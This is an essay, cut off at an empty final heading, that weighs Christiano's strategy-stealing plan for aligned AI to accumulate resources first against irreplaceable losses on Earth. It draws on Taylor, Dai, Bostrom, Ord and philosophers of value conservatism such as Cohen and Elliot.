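# Irreplaceable losses on Earth during rapid AI-driven growth

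## Accumulating first and choosing values later

Rapid AI-driven growth could destroy things on Earth that people value and that no amount of later wealth would bring back, including species, ecosystems, languages, cultures, historical records, and people who die before the growth benefits them. Several AI alignment researchers have worked out a plan in which aligned AI systems, which try to do what the people they work for want, first gather wealth and power on humans' behalf, and humans decide later how to use them. How good this plan is depends partly on how much such losses matter.

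People disagree about what a good long-run future would contain, and they may need centuries to work it out. An unaligned AI that already has a goal, such as the field's stock example of making as many paperclips as possible, can start at once and would get ahead of humans if they stopped to settle their values first. But money, energy and computing power are useful for almost any purpose, so humans can compete for them now and decide later what to use them for.

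### The strategy-stealing assumption

In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Paul Christiano (2019) imagines that an unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control the other 99%. He asks whether humans could expect at least 99% of the universe's resources to end up serving things that humans like. He splits the humans into 99 groups, each with as much as the AI has. If every group gains influence as effectively as the AI does, then by symmetry each ends up with as much as the AI, and humans together keep their 99%.

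The argument depends on what Christiano called the strategy-stealing assumption, a name taken from game theory. It holds that whatever an unaligned AI could do to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans could do something analogous and gain a similar amount of flexible influence. Christiano explained in the discussion under the post that the aligned AI would use the same procedure its rival used to find a strategy, so it would not have to watch the rival and imitate it. Making money is the easiest case, because the aligned AI can invest exactly as the unaligned one would, with the profits going to a different owner.

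Flexible influence means resources or power that the holder can decide how to use later. Christiano asked for flexible influence because humans do not yet know what they want in the long run. A bank balance is useful even to people who have not made up their minds, while a paperclip factory is valuable mainly to an agent that wants paperclips. Christiano thought that even an aligned AI that understood nothing about its user could look for a strategy that helps with many different long-term goals.

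The 99% figure rests on a theorem from Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*. In a unit-sum game, each player picks an action and receives a nonnegative share of a total, and the shares add up to one. If the game is also symmetric, a player's share depends on what the players do, not on who they are. Taylor proved that a coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players, for any whole number k above 1, can secure at least (k − 1)/k of the shares in expectation, provided it knows its opponents' policy. For k = 100, that is 99%. In the proof, the majority splits into k − 1 teams, each the size of the opposing coalition, and each team independently draws its actions from the opponents' probability distribution. By symmetry, every team has the same expected share as the opponents, so the opponents can expect no more than 1/k. Taylor noted a difficulty in applying this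 to the real world, where the best way to gain resources depends on facts such as an agent's location, so one agent's plan may not work for another.

Christiano did not think the assumption strictly true. He listed eleven ways it could fail, beginning with a failure to align AI at all, and concluded that it was still close enough to the truth to reason from. (Two of the eleven, humans' scruples about how they gain resources and their physical fragility, bear directly on whether humans can afford to spare Earth.)

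*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report on getting AI systems to disclose truthfully what they know, gives a fuller account of how the waiting would work. Its appendix describes a chain of delegation. Although a person today cannot judge the far future, she can judge which of several possible versions of herself tomorrow she would trust to decide next. She would prefer, for example, the one who has eaten to the one who missed a meal. Tomorrow's self makes the same choice about the day after, and so on, until someone far down the chain understands enough to say what the long-run future should hold. Meanwhile, the AI needs almost no information about what that distant person will want. It keeps humans safe, gains flexible influence for them, and uses that influence once they have made up their minds.

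The appendix lists what must be true for this strategy to be reasonable. Keeping humans safe and fairly happy must be relatively easy, even while the AI pursues complicated plans for gaining influence. People must also accept a future in which AI systems mostly wait for instructions and in the meantime do "the basics", as current moral views define them. The basics must be compatible with acquiring resources. The appendix leaves open whether they include keeping a rainforest standing. This matters because an AI that knows only that future people will not want to be powerless has little basis for predicting that they will miss a particular forest.

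More recently, William MacAskill made a related proposal in Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026). He proposed that society aim for an intermediate state from which it could reach a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. His provisional list of requirements for such a state includes material abundance and keeping a wide variety of futures possible. Another Forethought essay, *How to Make the Future Better*, suggests ways to keep options open, such as delaying decisions about the governance of space and making new global institutions explicitly temporary. Later generations can revise a temporary institution but cannot undo an extinction, so MacAskill's two requirements are in tension if the fastest way to reach abundance causes extinctions.

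### Keeping a share and getting a good outcome

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI alignment, pointed out in the comments on Christiano's post that people were using "strategy-stealing assumption" for two different claims. The narrow claim is that humans can gain as much flexible influence as a similarly sized unaligned AI, and so keep their share. The stronger claim adds that, given the nature of the universe and of human values, keeping that share leads to an acceptable outcome. Dai thought that people, himself included, switched between the two, and that Christiano had done so when he imagined arguing that a given AI design would turn out all right "under a strategy-stealing assumption".

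An invented example shows how the narrow claim can be true even when people lose many of their options. Suppose the world holds 100 units of wealth, of which humans own 99 and an unaligned AI owns one, and ten old forests stand on human land. The fastest way to grow is to turn all land over to mines and factories, so the AI does that on its land and the humans' aligned AI systems do the same on human land. Wealth rises to 100,000 units and humans own 99,000 of them, so they keep their 99% share and the narrow claim is true. But suppose growth that spared the forests would have reached the same 100,000 units some years later. At the start, people could then have had that wealth with any of 1,024 (2¹⁰) combinations of surviving forests, and now they can have it only with no forests.

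Irreplaceable losses shrink the set of realizable outcomes, the futures that can still come about no matter who holds the resources. Christiano wrote that the long-term outcome depends on how much influence different preferences have and on which outcomes are realizable. He set the second factor aside because he thought that distant stars, which nobody can yet affect, mostly determine it. Taylor's theorem doesn't account for this factor either, because shares in a unit-sum game add up to one by definition, regardless of the size of what is being divided or whether it includes forests.

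Dai later built a model in which the total itself shrinks, in a thread called *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn't work even for consequentialists*. Two players each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second by burning part of what they have. If player A burns an amount a and player B burns b, then A ends up with

(0.5 − a) + a/(a + b)

galaxies: what A kept of the first, plus a portion of the second in proportion to effort. A gains by burning more until the last unit burnt wins back exactly one unit, which happens when b/(a + b)² = 1. The players are in the same position, so a = b, and both come to 0.25. Each player finishes with three quarters of a galaxy, where a truce would have given each a whole one. The split stays at fifty-fifty throughout while a quarter of everything goes up in smoke.

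Dai offered the model in reply to a commenter who shared a guess that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had made earlier in the thread. Greenblatt wrote that a real race for space would probably burn only a small fraction of resources, since very little is needed to launch an enormous number of probes at close to the highest possible speed. He may be right about space. Another reply in the thread is more important for Earth. It says that once alignment is solved, the situation is mostly unit-sum for people who care mostly about long-run resources. That seems correct, but only for people with that priority. Ten forests are negligible to someone who counts only the total matter and energy at humanity's disposal. Someone who wants forests to exist would count their destruction as a real loss, so the situation is not unit-sum for them.

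An aligned AI could hedge against uncertainty about what its principals will want without keeping a little of everything they might want. Taylor considered this sort of hedging in an earlier post, *Pursuing convergent instrumental subgoals on the user's behalf*. In the example, the sun will turn either green or blue in ten years, and each solar panel absorbs only one of those colors. An AI whose user has no opinion can look at what everybody else buys. If 60% of all panels absorb green, it spends 60% of the user's panel budget on green ones, so the user's relative position is the same whichever color comes. This protects the user against rivals by matching their holdings, so if the rivals hold no forests, the AI won't keep any for the user either.

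In a comment on Christiano's post, Dai came close to this problem while listing further ways the assumption could fail. An unaligned AI might use up resources that serve human goals to get resources that serve its own, and an aligned AI might do the same, so that by the time humans worked out their goals it would be too late. He immediately withdrew the point. Christiano had said that the arrangement was temporary, and that people would move to a better-founded way of deciding, perhaps within a thousand years, before drawing on most of the universe's resources. This is a good answer for the universe as a whole but a much weaker one for Earth, because accumulation starts here, and an AI could use up everything on the planet before using a noticeable fraction of the resources elsewhere.

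The plan leaves room for restraint. Christiano told Dai that the AI should seek the kinds of resources its user considers valuable "without costs that the user would consider serious". If people already regard the loss of a forest as serious, their AI could spare it. But their AI would then be doing less than its rival to gain resources, and they may end up with a smaller share.

### What later wealth could buy

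An irreplaceable good is something people value that nobody can get back once it is destroyed, and whose loss nothing else can fully make up for. A burnt banknote is gone forever, but it isn't irreplaceable in this sense because another banknote fully makes up for its loss.

The banknote is easy to replace because people care about it only as an instance of a kind. A kind can have many instances, as a novel has many printed copies. A particular is one individual thing, such as the author's handwritten manuscript with its crossings-out, and it is lost when that thing is destroyed. Species and languages are kinds, while each person is a particular. A kind can survive the destruction of nearly all its instances and ends only when the last instance and the last usable record are gone, so losing the final copy matters far more than losing one of a thousand.

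Losses can then be sorted by what a very rich later civilization could still buy:

- **The same thing.** A museum that has sold a painting can buy it back.
- **Another of its kind.** A new copy of a book replaces a lost one.
- **A copy made from a record.** A printer can reset a book from a scan after every paper copy has burnt.
- **A different good of equal worth.** The original is gone, and something else makes up for it.
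- **Nothing.** No purchase makes up for the loss.

A printed novel is among the easiest things to replace. Anyone who loses a copy can buy another, and if no copies remain, a surviving file is enough to print more. Only particular objects, such as the author's manuscript, can't be fully replaced. A perfect facsimile gives a scholar every word and correction, but it is not the paper the author wrote on.

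An old forest is harder to classify as replaceable or irreplaceable. If the same trees, fungi and insects live elsewhere, people can plant a similar forest, but 600-year-old trees take about 600 years to grow, and extra money does little to speed that up. A civilization prepared to wait a thousand years before settling its values has time for this. If some species lived only in the lost forest, replanting will not bring them back. Recovering them depends on whether anyone kept their seeds, tissue or genomes and could make living things from them. The forest's particular history, as a place undisturbed since before anyone wrote about it, cannot be recovered.

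Once the last speaker of an unrecorded language dies, no other instance of it exists and there is no record to copy. Linguists can infer some of its features from related languages, if it had any, but even if wealth paid for a great deal of this work, it would not recover what people actually said. Only a different good of equal worth could then make up for the loss, if such a good exists. While a language still has speakers, though, linguists can make it easier to recover by recording them, which gives later generations something to work from.

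A person who dies is irreplaceable in the strictest sense. A child born later is somebody else, and letters and photographs do not amount to the person who left them. Christiano thought that storing living people to revive them later was workable, though most people would be very unhappy if it became necessary. Even that option is unavailable for someone whose body and brain nobody preserved. A new and happy life might be a different good of equal worth for the world, but it does not benefit the person who died.

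These placements mix questions of fact with questions of value. Biology, technology and what people happened to keep determine whether a later civilization could regrow a forest or rebuild a language from recordings. But whether some other good is worth as much as the lost one depends on what people value, which the plan leaves for later. The destruction would come earlier, during the accumulation period, when AI systems rapidly build up wealth and industry before people have settled what these are for.

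People who accept all of this can still draw four different conclusions about the plan. The first is that losses on Earth are sad but small compared with what accumulation secures, so humans should keep their share first and mourn afterwards. The second is that no amount of wealth can make up for some losses, and a plan that permits them fails by its own standards. The third is that the largest loss is the deaths of people who don't live to see the outcome. The fourth is that humans should set Earth aside and let the growth happen elsewhere.

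## The view that losses on Earth are small beside what accumulation secures

People who want humans to keep their share first and mourn losses on Earth afterwards think nearly everything of value that could ever exist lies in the future and far from Earth. They may still value forests and languages, but they think a very small change in humanity's chance of reaching that future value matters more than a large loss on Earth.

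### What the distant stars leave open

Christiano treated the set of achievable outcomes as nearly fixed because they depend mostly on distant stars. He allowed that a civilization that colonizes space sooner will have more resources, but astronomical events unfold over billions of years, and decisions today might move the date of colonization by decades. Over a billion years, a thirty-year delay would lose about three parts in a hundred million of those resources. If he is right, present decisions affect the long-term outcome mainly by causing extinction or by changing how much influence different preferences have. This is why keeping humans' share of influence looks so important to him.

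Earth supplies very little of the energy within reach. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse estimate in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that about 10 billion galaxies are reachable, each with around 100 billion stars, or 10²¹ stars in all. Earth catches about two billionths of the Sun's output. If the other stars were like the Sun, the sunlight that falls on Earth would be about two parts in 10³⁰ of the energy available.

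These figures measure only resources, though, and other stars cannot replace a lost species such as the tiger. For anyone who wants more than resources, the distant-stars argument is weaker the more their long-run goals concern Earth.

Christiano listed eleven ways the strategy-stealing assumption could fail, the last being that people care about many things besides influence over the far future. If an unaligned AI with 1% of the world's resources spends everything on influence, while humans spend only a tenth of what they have, the AI could end up with about 10% of the influence. As a first approximation, Christiano suggested considering only people's long-term preferences. People who care less than average about the long term then have less weight in the overall mix of preferences. The AI gains a one-time advantage, which the majority might recover, for instance by taxing savers. He thought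 short-term wishes would mostly be compatible with defense and gathering resources, though he wasn't confident of it.

Dai called this "too glib", but his worry was the opposite of a conservationist's. If people would wish on reflection that they had given the long term far more weight, even a one-time loss of influence could deprive them of much of the universe's potential value, which is a reason to accumulate harder. A conservationist would object that Earth still matters under this advice. Following it means setting aside somebody's wish to walk in a forest next summer, but the wish for the forest to still stand in ten thousand years is as long-term as any wish to fill galaxies with happy people.

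### What one language weighs

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the argument from scale in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). He started from total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the most total well-being, counting everyone who ever lives. He assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, contains about 10¹³ stars. If each star could support 10 billion people, each second of delay in colonizing the supercluster would mean more than ten trillion fewer lives. If the stars instead powered computers running simulated minds, the figure would be about 10²⁹ lives per second.

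These numbers look like an argument for haste, but Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more. An existential risk is one that could wipe out intelligent life from Earth or permanently and drastically cut its potential. Galaxies last for billions of years. If the future lasts one billion years at a steady level of value, then raising the chance of having it by one percentage point is worth 1% of a billion years, or 10 million years. A total utilitarian should therefore accept a delay of over 10 million years to cut existential risk by one point. (Bostrom noted that the sum changes for someone who cares mainly about people already alive, a case he took up again in 2026.)

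To put a species or a language into the same sum, one needs a formula for things that go on being valuable for as long as they last. Toby Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, provides one. He plots the value of humanity at each moment against time, so the value of the whole future is the area under the curve. This equals the average value per year, v̄, multiplied by the number of years, τ. Saving an ecosystem, a species or a work of art adds a fixed amount δv to every year, so it is worth

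δv × τ.

Reducing existential risk multiplies the whole area. If the chance of survival rises from 80% to 81%, the expected value of the future rises by a factor of 81/80, or 1.0125, and the improvement is worth

0.0125 × v̄ × τ.

The number of years appears in both expressions, so it cancels out. Saving the species is better only if its share of the value of an average future year is larger than the proportional rise in the odds of survival.

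The table applies Ord's formulas to an invented case in which one language makes up a millionth of all the value in the world today. In this case, the future lasts a billion years, its value climbs quickly to a plateau, and nobody can change the date it ends.

| Value of a future year, compared with today | Longest delay worth accepting to save the language | Proportional rise in the odds of survival that cancels out its loss |
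|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1,000 years | 1 in 2 million |
| 1,000 times | 1 year | 1 in a billion |
| A billion times | About half a minute | 1 in 10¹⁵ |

Ord thought a factor of a billion or more was quite possible. At that factor, counting many losses together hardly strengthens the case for preventing them. If everything irreplaceable on Earth made up half the value in today's world, a rise of one in two billion in the odds of survival would outweigh all of it. The formula also overstates the value of things that cannot leave Earth, because Earth will stay habitable for only about another billion years, while a civilization among the stars could last at least a thousand times as long.

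The delay column is the weaker part of the case. It depends on humanity's end coming on a fixed date, so that each year of delay shortens the plateau by a year. If humanity causes its own end, for example through a dangerous technology, postponing everything by a year postpones the end too. On Ord's simplest model, humanity then loses nothing by waiting and gets one more year like this one.

Defenders of the view therefore have a stronger case if they argue from survival and influence rather than speed. If an unaligned AI does nothing valuable with what it takes, losing a fraction of the universe to it is as bad as the same proportional fall in the odds of survival. On the figures in the table's middle row, sparing the language would be a mistake if it reduced humans' eventual share by more than a billionth. Whether restraint would reduce their share at all is a factual question that the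 argument from scale doesn't settle.

### Leaving the decision to wiser successors

A second argument for accumulating first is that later people, advised by far better AI, will make nearly every decision better. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe and then limit a version of this argument, in which superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) either is misaligned and takes over, so that no other preparation matters, or is aligned and can solve the remaining problems. They agree that postponing is often right. If AI is about to transform drug discovery, searching for drugs by hand today achieves little, because later work will far exceed it. By the same reasoning, someone could argue that a civilization with a century's worth of new biology will restore ecosystems better than people can now protect them, and will also know which ones most deserve restoring.

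MacAskill and Moorhouse make exceptions for problems that arrive before AI can help with them and for opportunities that expire early. Treaties can take years to negotiate, and rival countries are more likely to agree to share power while neither knows which will win. Work done now can also change when AI advice becomes available, and to whom. In some cases they would rather postpone the event than the decision, and they suggest an international agreement not to send settlement probes beyond the Solar System for a time, so that people can first work out how to govern what lies there.

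An endangered species fits the exception for opportunities that expire, since people can delay deciding whether to save it only while it still exists. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that an industrial explosion, in which automated factories and robots build more of themselves at an accelerating rate, could cause environmental destruction and disrupt nonhuman life in ways that are hard to reverse. In their extreme example, fusion plants produce half as much power as the sunlight that reaches Earth, and the waste heat warms the planet by tens of degrees. They discuss this under highly destructive technologies, which they think may need attention before superintelligence arrives.

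Defenders can reply that successors don't need the forest itself, only something to rebuild it from, such as frozen seeds and tissue, or recordings in the case of a language. This is a fair reply for kinds, such as a species, but not for particulars, such as one specific forest. It also commits defenders to some spending, because somebody has to collect the seeds and make the recordings before the originals are lost, including for species and languages that nobody yet has a reason to think important.

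### Putting forests and galaxies on one scale

The arithmetic works only if the value of a language and the value of a galaxy are amounts of the same thing. Ord acknowledges that his method requires value to be at least roughly quantitative, so that adding it up makes sense, and each contribution to belong to a particular time. He also says the method has no bearing on parts of morality unrelated to value, such as unbreakable rules. Someone who thinks exterminating a species is simply wrong will not accept any figure for δv.

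Bostrom answered a milder version of this objection well. He pointed out that the argument doesn't require utilitarianism. People may also value friendship, knowledge, beauty and diversity, and some of these may add less as the population grows. The conclusion still roughly holds as long as a significant part of what they value keeps growing with the number of lives, because in a large enough future that part far outweighs the others.

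This argument works for someone who values forests among other things and is willing to add everything together. It fails if nothing a person values keeps growing in that way. Suppose the value of human flourishing levels off at ten times its present level, however many galaxies people settle. A language worth a millionth of today's world is then worth a ten-millionth of an average future year, which is still very little. But if everything irreplaceable on Earth makes up half of today's value, losing it now removes 5% of the value of the future. Few people would call that small, since it is as bad as a fall in the chance of survival from 80% to 76%.

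Defenders might add that people who reject a common scale use one anyway. A government that builds a road through a wood has decided that the road is worth more. This is true, but such decisions are little help in judging how much Earth is worth relative to 10²¹ stars. Nobody has experience of trades that large, and people's intuitions about them may be unreliable in either direction.

### Guessing at values nobody has chosen yet

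A more awkward problem for the plan is that calling the losses on Earth small assumes people won't end up wanting much of what they are losing. But they are supposed to accumulate first because they don't yet know what they will want.

Christiano had given reasons for expecting this in *Why might the future be good?* (2013), where he argued that selection favors patience. Patient investors earn higher returns, and people who care about the far future do more to shape it, so over the centuries influence should pass to those who planned furthest ahead at the start. He expected these long-term values to be broadly similar once people had reflected on them, and to move toward more universal concern as basic needs were met. He considered even a special attachment to one's own nation or species only a modest distortion of wanting people in general to flourish. He guessed that, judged by his own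 values, a world built on humanity's combined long-term values would be perhaps ten times worse than one built on his own, and probably not a thousand times worse. His values were roughly aggregative, meaning that a world with twice as many happy people is twice as good.

The argument from patience is persuasive, but it applies equally to people who want more happy lives and people who want tigers. Someone who wants tigers to exist in a million years has the same reason to save and invest as someone who wants to populate a galaxy. Christiano thought that once agents can plan properly over long periods, selection should stop favoring some goals over others. He acknowledged that his evidence about what people want in the long run came mostly from academics and intellectuals. When a commenter pressed him, he also agreed that values could change in important ways during a transition to machine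 intelligence.

Another difficulty is that the table gives a language a fixed value, so its importance shrinks as the future gets larger. Later people might instead treat the living world as a fixed proportion of what makes their civilization good, however large that civilization becomes. Damage to the living world would then be what Ord calls a diminution, a proportional cut in the value of every later moment. Such a loss grows with the size of the future, as the loss from extinction does.

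Suppose there is a 10% chance that people will conclude, after long reflection, that life on Earth accounts for 1% of everything they value. Destroying it would then reduce the future's expected value by 0.1%. At Bostrom's exchange rate, people should accept a delay of a million years to avoid that. If ten million species shared the amount equally, each would be worth a delay of about five weeks. If the chance were one in a million rather than 10%, saving all life on Earth would still justify waiting ten years. These probabilities are invented, but they show that a very small doubt about later values can matter when the stakes are this large. Defenders of the view reason the same way about existential risk.

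Defenders of this view can answer that the calculation depends on how one compares different sets of values. It gave every possible set the same total to distribute, so the tiger lover's future counted for as much as the total utilitarian's. If one counts in happy lives instead, the possibility that vast populations matter has far higher stakes and dominates the sum. There is no agreed way to choose between these units. Defenders may choose the one that favors their conclusion, but they then assume something substantial about value before the reflection has taken place.

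### Sacrificing each present for a larger future

People who sacrifice Earth for the Solar System can later use the same reasoning to sacrifice the Solar System for a galaxy, and then the galaxy for a supercluster. If they always give up what they have for something bigger, they never get to enjoy any of it, which is an old paradox for utilitarians.

The usual reply is that the sequence ends. The reachable universe and the time before usable energy runs out are both finite, so there is a largest future to work toward. Long intervals also separate the steps, and people can live well during them. In Christiano's plan, the waiting lasts perhaps a thousand years. This reply resolves the paradox in its strict form, but ending the sequence does not bring back what people gave up along the way. If each stage uses up whatever is particular to it, the people at the end will have few of the things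 their predecessors loved, despite having a great deal of matter and energy.

The same sums apply to people. At Bostrom's higher estimate of 10²⁹ lives a second, a delay of less than a tenth of a billionth of a billionth of a second outweighs the lives of all eight billion people now on Earth. The utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer warned about this kind of reasoning in an essay that Common Dreams (2021) republished. He took up Émile Torres's criticism of longtermism, the view that the far future deserves great moral weight. Torres argued that seeing current problems through longtermism can shrink them "to almost nothing" and excuse almost anything that might help humanity spread beyond Earth. Singer did not suggest that anyone now making such arguments would accept atrocities, but he observed that Marx had not foreseen what a regime acting in his name would do. He advised reducing the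 risk of extinction by means that also benefit people alive now and in the near future.

Christiano's plan does not have this consequence, because the AI has to keep humans safe while it accumulates. But the argument from scale can't justify that protection, since people alive today are as negligible in the sum as forests are. Defenders can say that people have rights and forests don't. Many moral philosophers would agree, although languages are a harder case because their speakers may have a claim to keep them. Once defenders accept protection for people, though, they need more than the size of the universe to show that nothing else on Earth should be protected.

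They can also point out that expansion may not require repeated sacrifices. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that accelerating 10 billion one-kilogram probes, one for each reachable galaxy, to 99% of the speed of light would take less energy than the Sun emits in a minute. A civilization with industry around the Sun could send them without giving up much of what it had. That makes the endless sequence of sacrifices less likely, but it also weakens the case for the first one. Humans could perhaps leave much of Earth alone as a compromise with those who care about it, provided they can build the industry in space without using up the planet first.

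## The view that no later wealth can make up for some losses

Several philosophers think some things deserve keeping for their own sake, and that someone who swaps one of them for something better has still lost something. They reject the assumption that value is a single quantity, so that enough of it in one place makes up for what is missing in another. Calculations that make the value of a language look small compared with that of a galaxy rely on this assumption. If these philosophers are right, the wealth that humans gain during the accumulation period may not make up for everything they destroy to get it.

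### Cohen's case for keeping what exists

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, defended a bias toward keeping valuable things even when something more valuable could replace them. Cohen was a socialist, and the conservatism of the title is about value, not party politics. One of his examples is a fine statue that a sculptor would have to destroy to make a slightly better one. Cohen argued that anyone who happily accepts this exchange treats the first statue as a mere container for beauty. The argument has four steps:

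1. A thing with intrinsic value, meaning value apart from its consequences, is worth cherishing.
2. If a thing is worth cherishing, people have reason to regret its destruction as such, whatever replaces it.
3. People who care only about how much value there is never have that reason. They regret a destruction only if nothing equally good replaces what they lost.
4. So it is a mistake to care only about amounts, and people are right to favor valuable things that already exist.

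The third step is true by definition. The second relies on a difference between valuing and cherishing. People can sensibly decide to value a car until a better one comes along, but they cannot decide to cherish a painting on those terms. Most of the disagreement is about the first step. A critic can say that a thing deserves cherishing only if someone has a personal tie to it. Cohen recognized such ties, and wrote that he had kept an eraser throughout his career and would not have exchanged it for an identical one. But he thought a valuable painting deserves keeping even if nobody is attached to it.

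Matthes (2013), in *History, Value, and Irreplaceability*, gives an example of something that is valuable in itself but replaceable. A child steals a bunch of wild flowers that someone has picked. The flowers were beautiful in themselves, but the person picks another bunch just like it from the same field and has nothing to regret. Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, agrees that people should care about valuable things, and not only about the value in them, but doubts that this rules out replacement. A collector who loses one of Princess Diana's dresses while acquiring another may love such dresses for their own sake and still have little reason for regret.

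Cohen's bias also has a limit. Bader (2013), reviewing *Finding Oneself in the Other*, a collection of Cohen's essays, expresses it as an inequality. Let x be the value of the existing thing, y the value of its replacement, and Δ(x) the extra weight that the existing thing gets for already being there. People should then make the exchange only if

y − x > Δ(x).

Suppose a forest is worth 100 and the extra weight is always a tenth of a thing's value, so 10 here. Clearing the forest for a park worth 105 would be wrong, but clearing it for a town worth 112 would be right. If people build the park anyway, it now exists and has an extra weight of 10.5. Replacing it with the town would gain only 7, so they should keep the park even though building it was wrong.

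Bader concluded that assigning extra value to existing things is probably the wrong way to express Cohen's insight, and suggested that such things have a status people should respect. The example also raises a problem for accumulating wealth first and deciding later what it is for. The people who decide will live among whatever replaced the forests, and under Cohen's principle they should favor those replacements.

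### Elliot's argument against perfect restoration

Robert Elliot, in *Faking Nature* (1982), considered a company that wants to clear coastal dunes to mine rutile, a titanium ore, and promises to rebuild them afterwards. The company says any loss is temporary. Elliot called this claim the restoration thesis, which holds that creating something of equal value later compensates for destroying the original. Someone who expects superintelligent engineers to rebuild Earth's forests makes the same promise on a larger scale.

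Elliot granted, for the sake of argument, that the restoration would be so good that close inspection could not reveal it. His case against the thesis is roughly this:

1. People value a wild place partly for its origins, because natural processes formed it without human direction and it has an unbroken connection with the past.
2. A restored place has different origins, because people made it.
3. No later work can change how a place came about.
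4. So even a perfect restoration lacks part of what made the original valuable.

Elliot supported the first step with comparisons. Someone receives what they believe is a Vermeer and is disappointed to learn that it is an exact replica of one that no longer exists, though the picture looks the same as before. The owner of a delicate bone carving stops treasuring it after learning that somebody committed murder to get the bone. Elliot had long admired a stand of mountain ash, a tall eucalypt, and thought less of it after learning that people had planted it to replace a burnt forest.

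Elliot argued that restoration can do harm even if nobody finds out, just as a thief who secretly replaces a real Vermeer with a perfect copy still takes something valuable from its owner. He also denied that fencing off a wilderness turns it into a human product, because a fence preserves the land's continuity with the past, whereas restoration comes after someone has broken that continuity.

Light (1998), in *Restoration of Art and Restoration of Nature*, rejected the comparison with forgery and distinguished malicious restoration, which people promise in order to justify damage, from other kinds. This seems right, since volunteers who replant a hillside that somebody else stripped a century ago aren't faking anything. But a plan to clear a forest now because AI could rebuild it later is close to the malicious kind, and Elliot's complaint still applies to it.

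But Elliot thought a restored forest was worth far more than a plastic one, and that other considerations could outweigh the loss of the original. He advised environmentalists to argue mainly that restoration doesn't work in practice, since this persuades people with very different values. Much better technology could make restoration work, and conservationists would then have to rely on the value of a place's origins.

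### When a history makes something irreplaceable

If origins matter, everything may seem irreplaceable, because everything has its own history. Matthes calls this the proliferation problem. A stolen umbrella has a history as particular as a cathedral's, but its owner is happy with a new one. Matthes therefore calls something meaningfully irreplaceable if and only if no substitute would be valuable in the same way. A thing's history makes it irreplaceable only if it gives the thing a kind of value that nothing else has.

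In *Irreplaceability and Unique Value* (2004), Grau uses an example to show that whether people accept a substitute depends on what they care about. A collector who wants a guitar that Jimi Hendrix owned will refuse a replica but may accept any of Hendrix's guitars, while one who wants the guitar he played at Woodstock will accept only that guitar. Grau suggests that people can value redwoods in the first way, accepting one tree as a substitute for another.

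Matthes goes further and separates historical value from irreplaceability altogether. Suppose a grandfather's ring could split into two rings with the same past. Each would be a perfect substitute for the other, but the family would still treasure both for their connection with him. The last umbrella on Earth would be irreplaceable if nobody could make another, but people might want it only to keep off the rain.

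In the earlier example of ten old forests, the result of this test depends on what makes the forests valuable. If people value them only as land that nobody has ever cleared, losing one leaves nine substitutes. If each forest is the home of a different people, each may be irreplaceable. The test also helps people choose what to protect when they cannot protect everything. Matthes suggests in a footnote that one species with a long evolutionary line of its own might deserve saving ahead of four that have close relatives.

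The case is clearest for people. Grau imagines that a close friend leaves for another planet forever and an exact duplicate takes over her life on Earth. Most people would feel that they had lost someone, even though the duplicate has all her qualities and anyone who loved only those qualities would have nothing to miss. Grau explains this by the history that two people have made together, which a newly created duplicate has no part in.

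### Attachment and the people who decide later

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues that the reason to preserve things comes from what it means to value them. As Nebel reconstructs the argument, valuing something involves being attached to it and seeing oneself as having reasons to preserve it. People can only be attached to things they are acquainted with, and they cannot be acquainted with something that does not exist yet. They may expect to love a replacement, but they cannot yet value it as they value what they already have. If what they value is worth valuing, they have reason to keep it.

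This explains why people can let wild flowers go while refusing to part with a family home, but not why anyone should protect a place that nobody has visited. Nebel objects that people would have reason to save a great ecosystem even if nobody recognized its value. Rapid industrial growth could destroy many things whose value nobody has recognized, including species that no biologist has described.

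Scheffler's account also makes it harder to trust the judgment of later generations. Suppose industry destroys the coral reefs, and two centuries later people who have never seen one say they don't miss them. Their contentment is weak evidence that the loss was small, because nobody who was attached to a reef is left to ask. They are like the owner of the fake Vermeer who never notices the theft. A defender of accumulation can reply that these people would have films, scientific records and excellent AI advisers, and might understand reefs better than anyone does today. Nebel also notes that people value parts of their heritage they never experienced. But this reply assumes that someone made the records and that later people care enough to look at them.

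*Conservatism and Justified Attachment* (Quigley, 2024) argues that we have reason to preserve things because people feel pain when they lose what they are attached to. This account is easier to reconcile with the plan. If that pain were the only reason to preserve things, a slow change that let each generation grow attached to something new might do little harm, though Cohen and Elliot would say that something valuable had still been lost.

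### Three claims about compensation

People who call a loss irreplaceable may mean that it is irreversible, that making up for it would be very expensive, or that nothing could make up for it. The accumulation plan is compatible with many losses being irreversible. A government that floods a valley for a reservoir cannot give the valley back to its residents, but they might agree that new houses and good land elsewhere leave them no worse off.

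The plan can also work when a loss takes a lot of wealth to make up for, as long as humans gain more than that by causing it. Suppose clearing a forest adds 50 units to later wealth, and later people would need 30 units of other goods to be as well off as they would have been with the forest. Clearing it leaves them 20 units better off, but if they would need 80, it leaves them 30 units worse off.

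Defenders of the plan promise that people who gain enough flexible influence can get whatever they turn out to want, or something as good, so they must deny that the plan causes any loss that no amount of wealth could make up for. They could drop the promise in some cases and call the destruction a lesser evil, for example because an unaligned AI would otherwise take control. That might justify the destruction, but the plan would still have closed off some of the outcomes it was supposed to keep available.

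The philosophers' arguments better support the view that some losses are hard to make up for than the view that nothing could make up for them. A gain larger than Δ(x) would outweigh Cohen's bias. Matthes says that the owner of an irreplaceable painting may have good reason to sell it, since very different kinds of value can still be comparable in amount. *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* (2021) argues that people who judge actions by their outcomes can explain many of Cohen's examples by counting historical significance as a kind of value. Ord's sum could then include the value of an old temple's history.

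However, a gain can outweigh a loss without making up for it. Cohen described a conservative who thinks that a new building is the greatest ever and that it was right to build it, but who is still distraught that the old one is gone. Anyone arguing that nothing could make up for such a loss has to ask who would be compensated.

### Compensation paid to the wrong party

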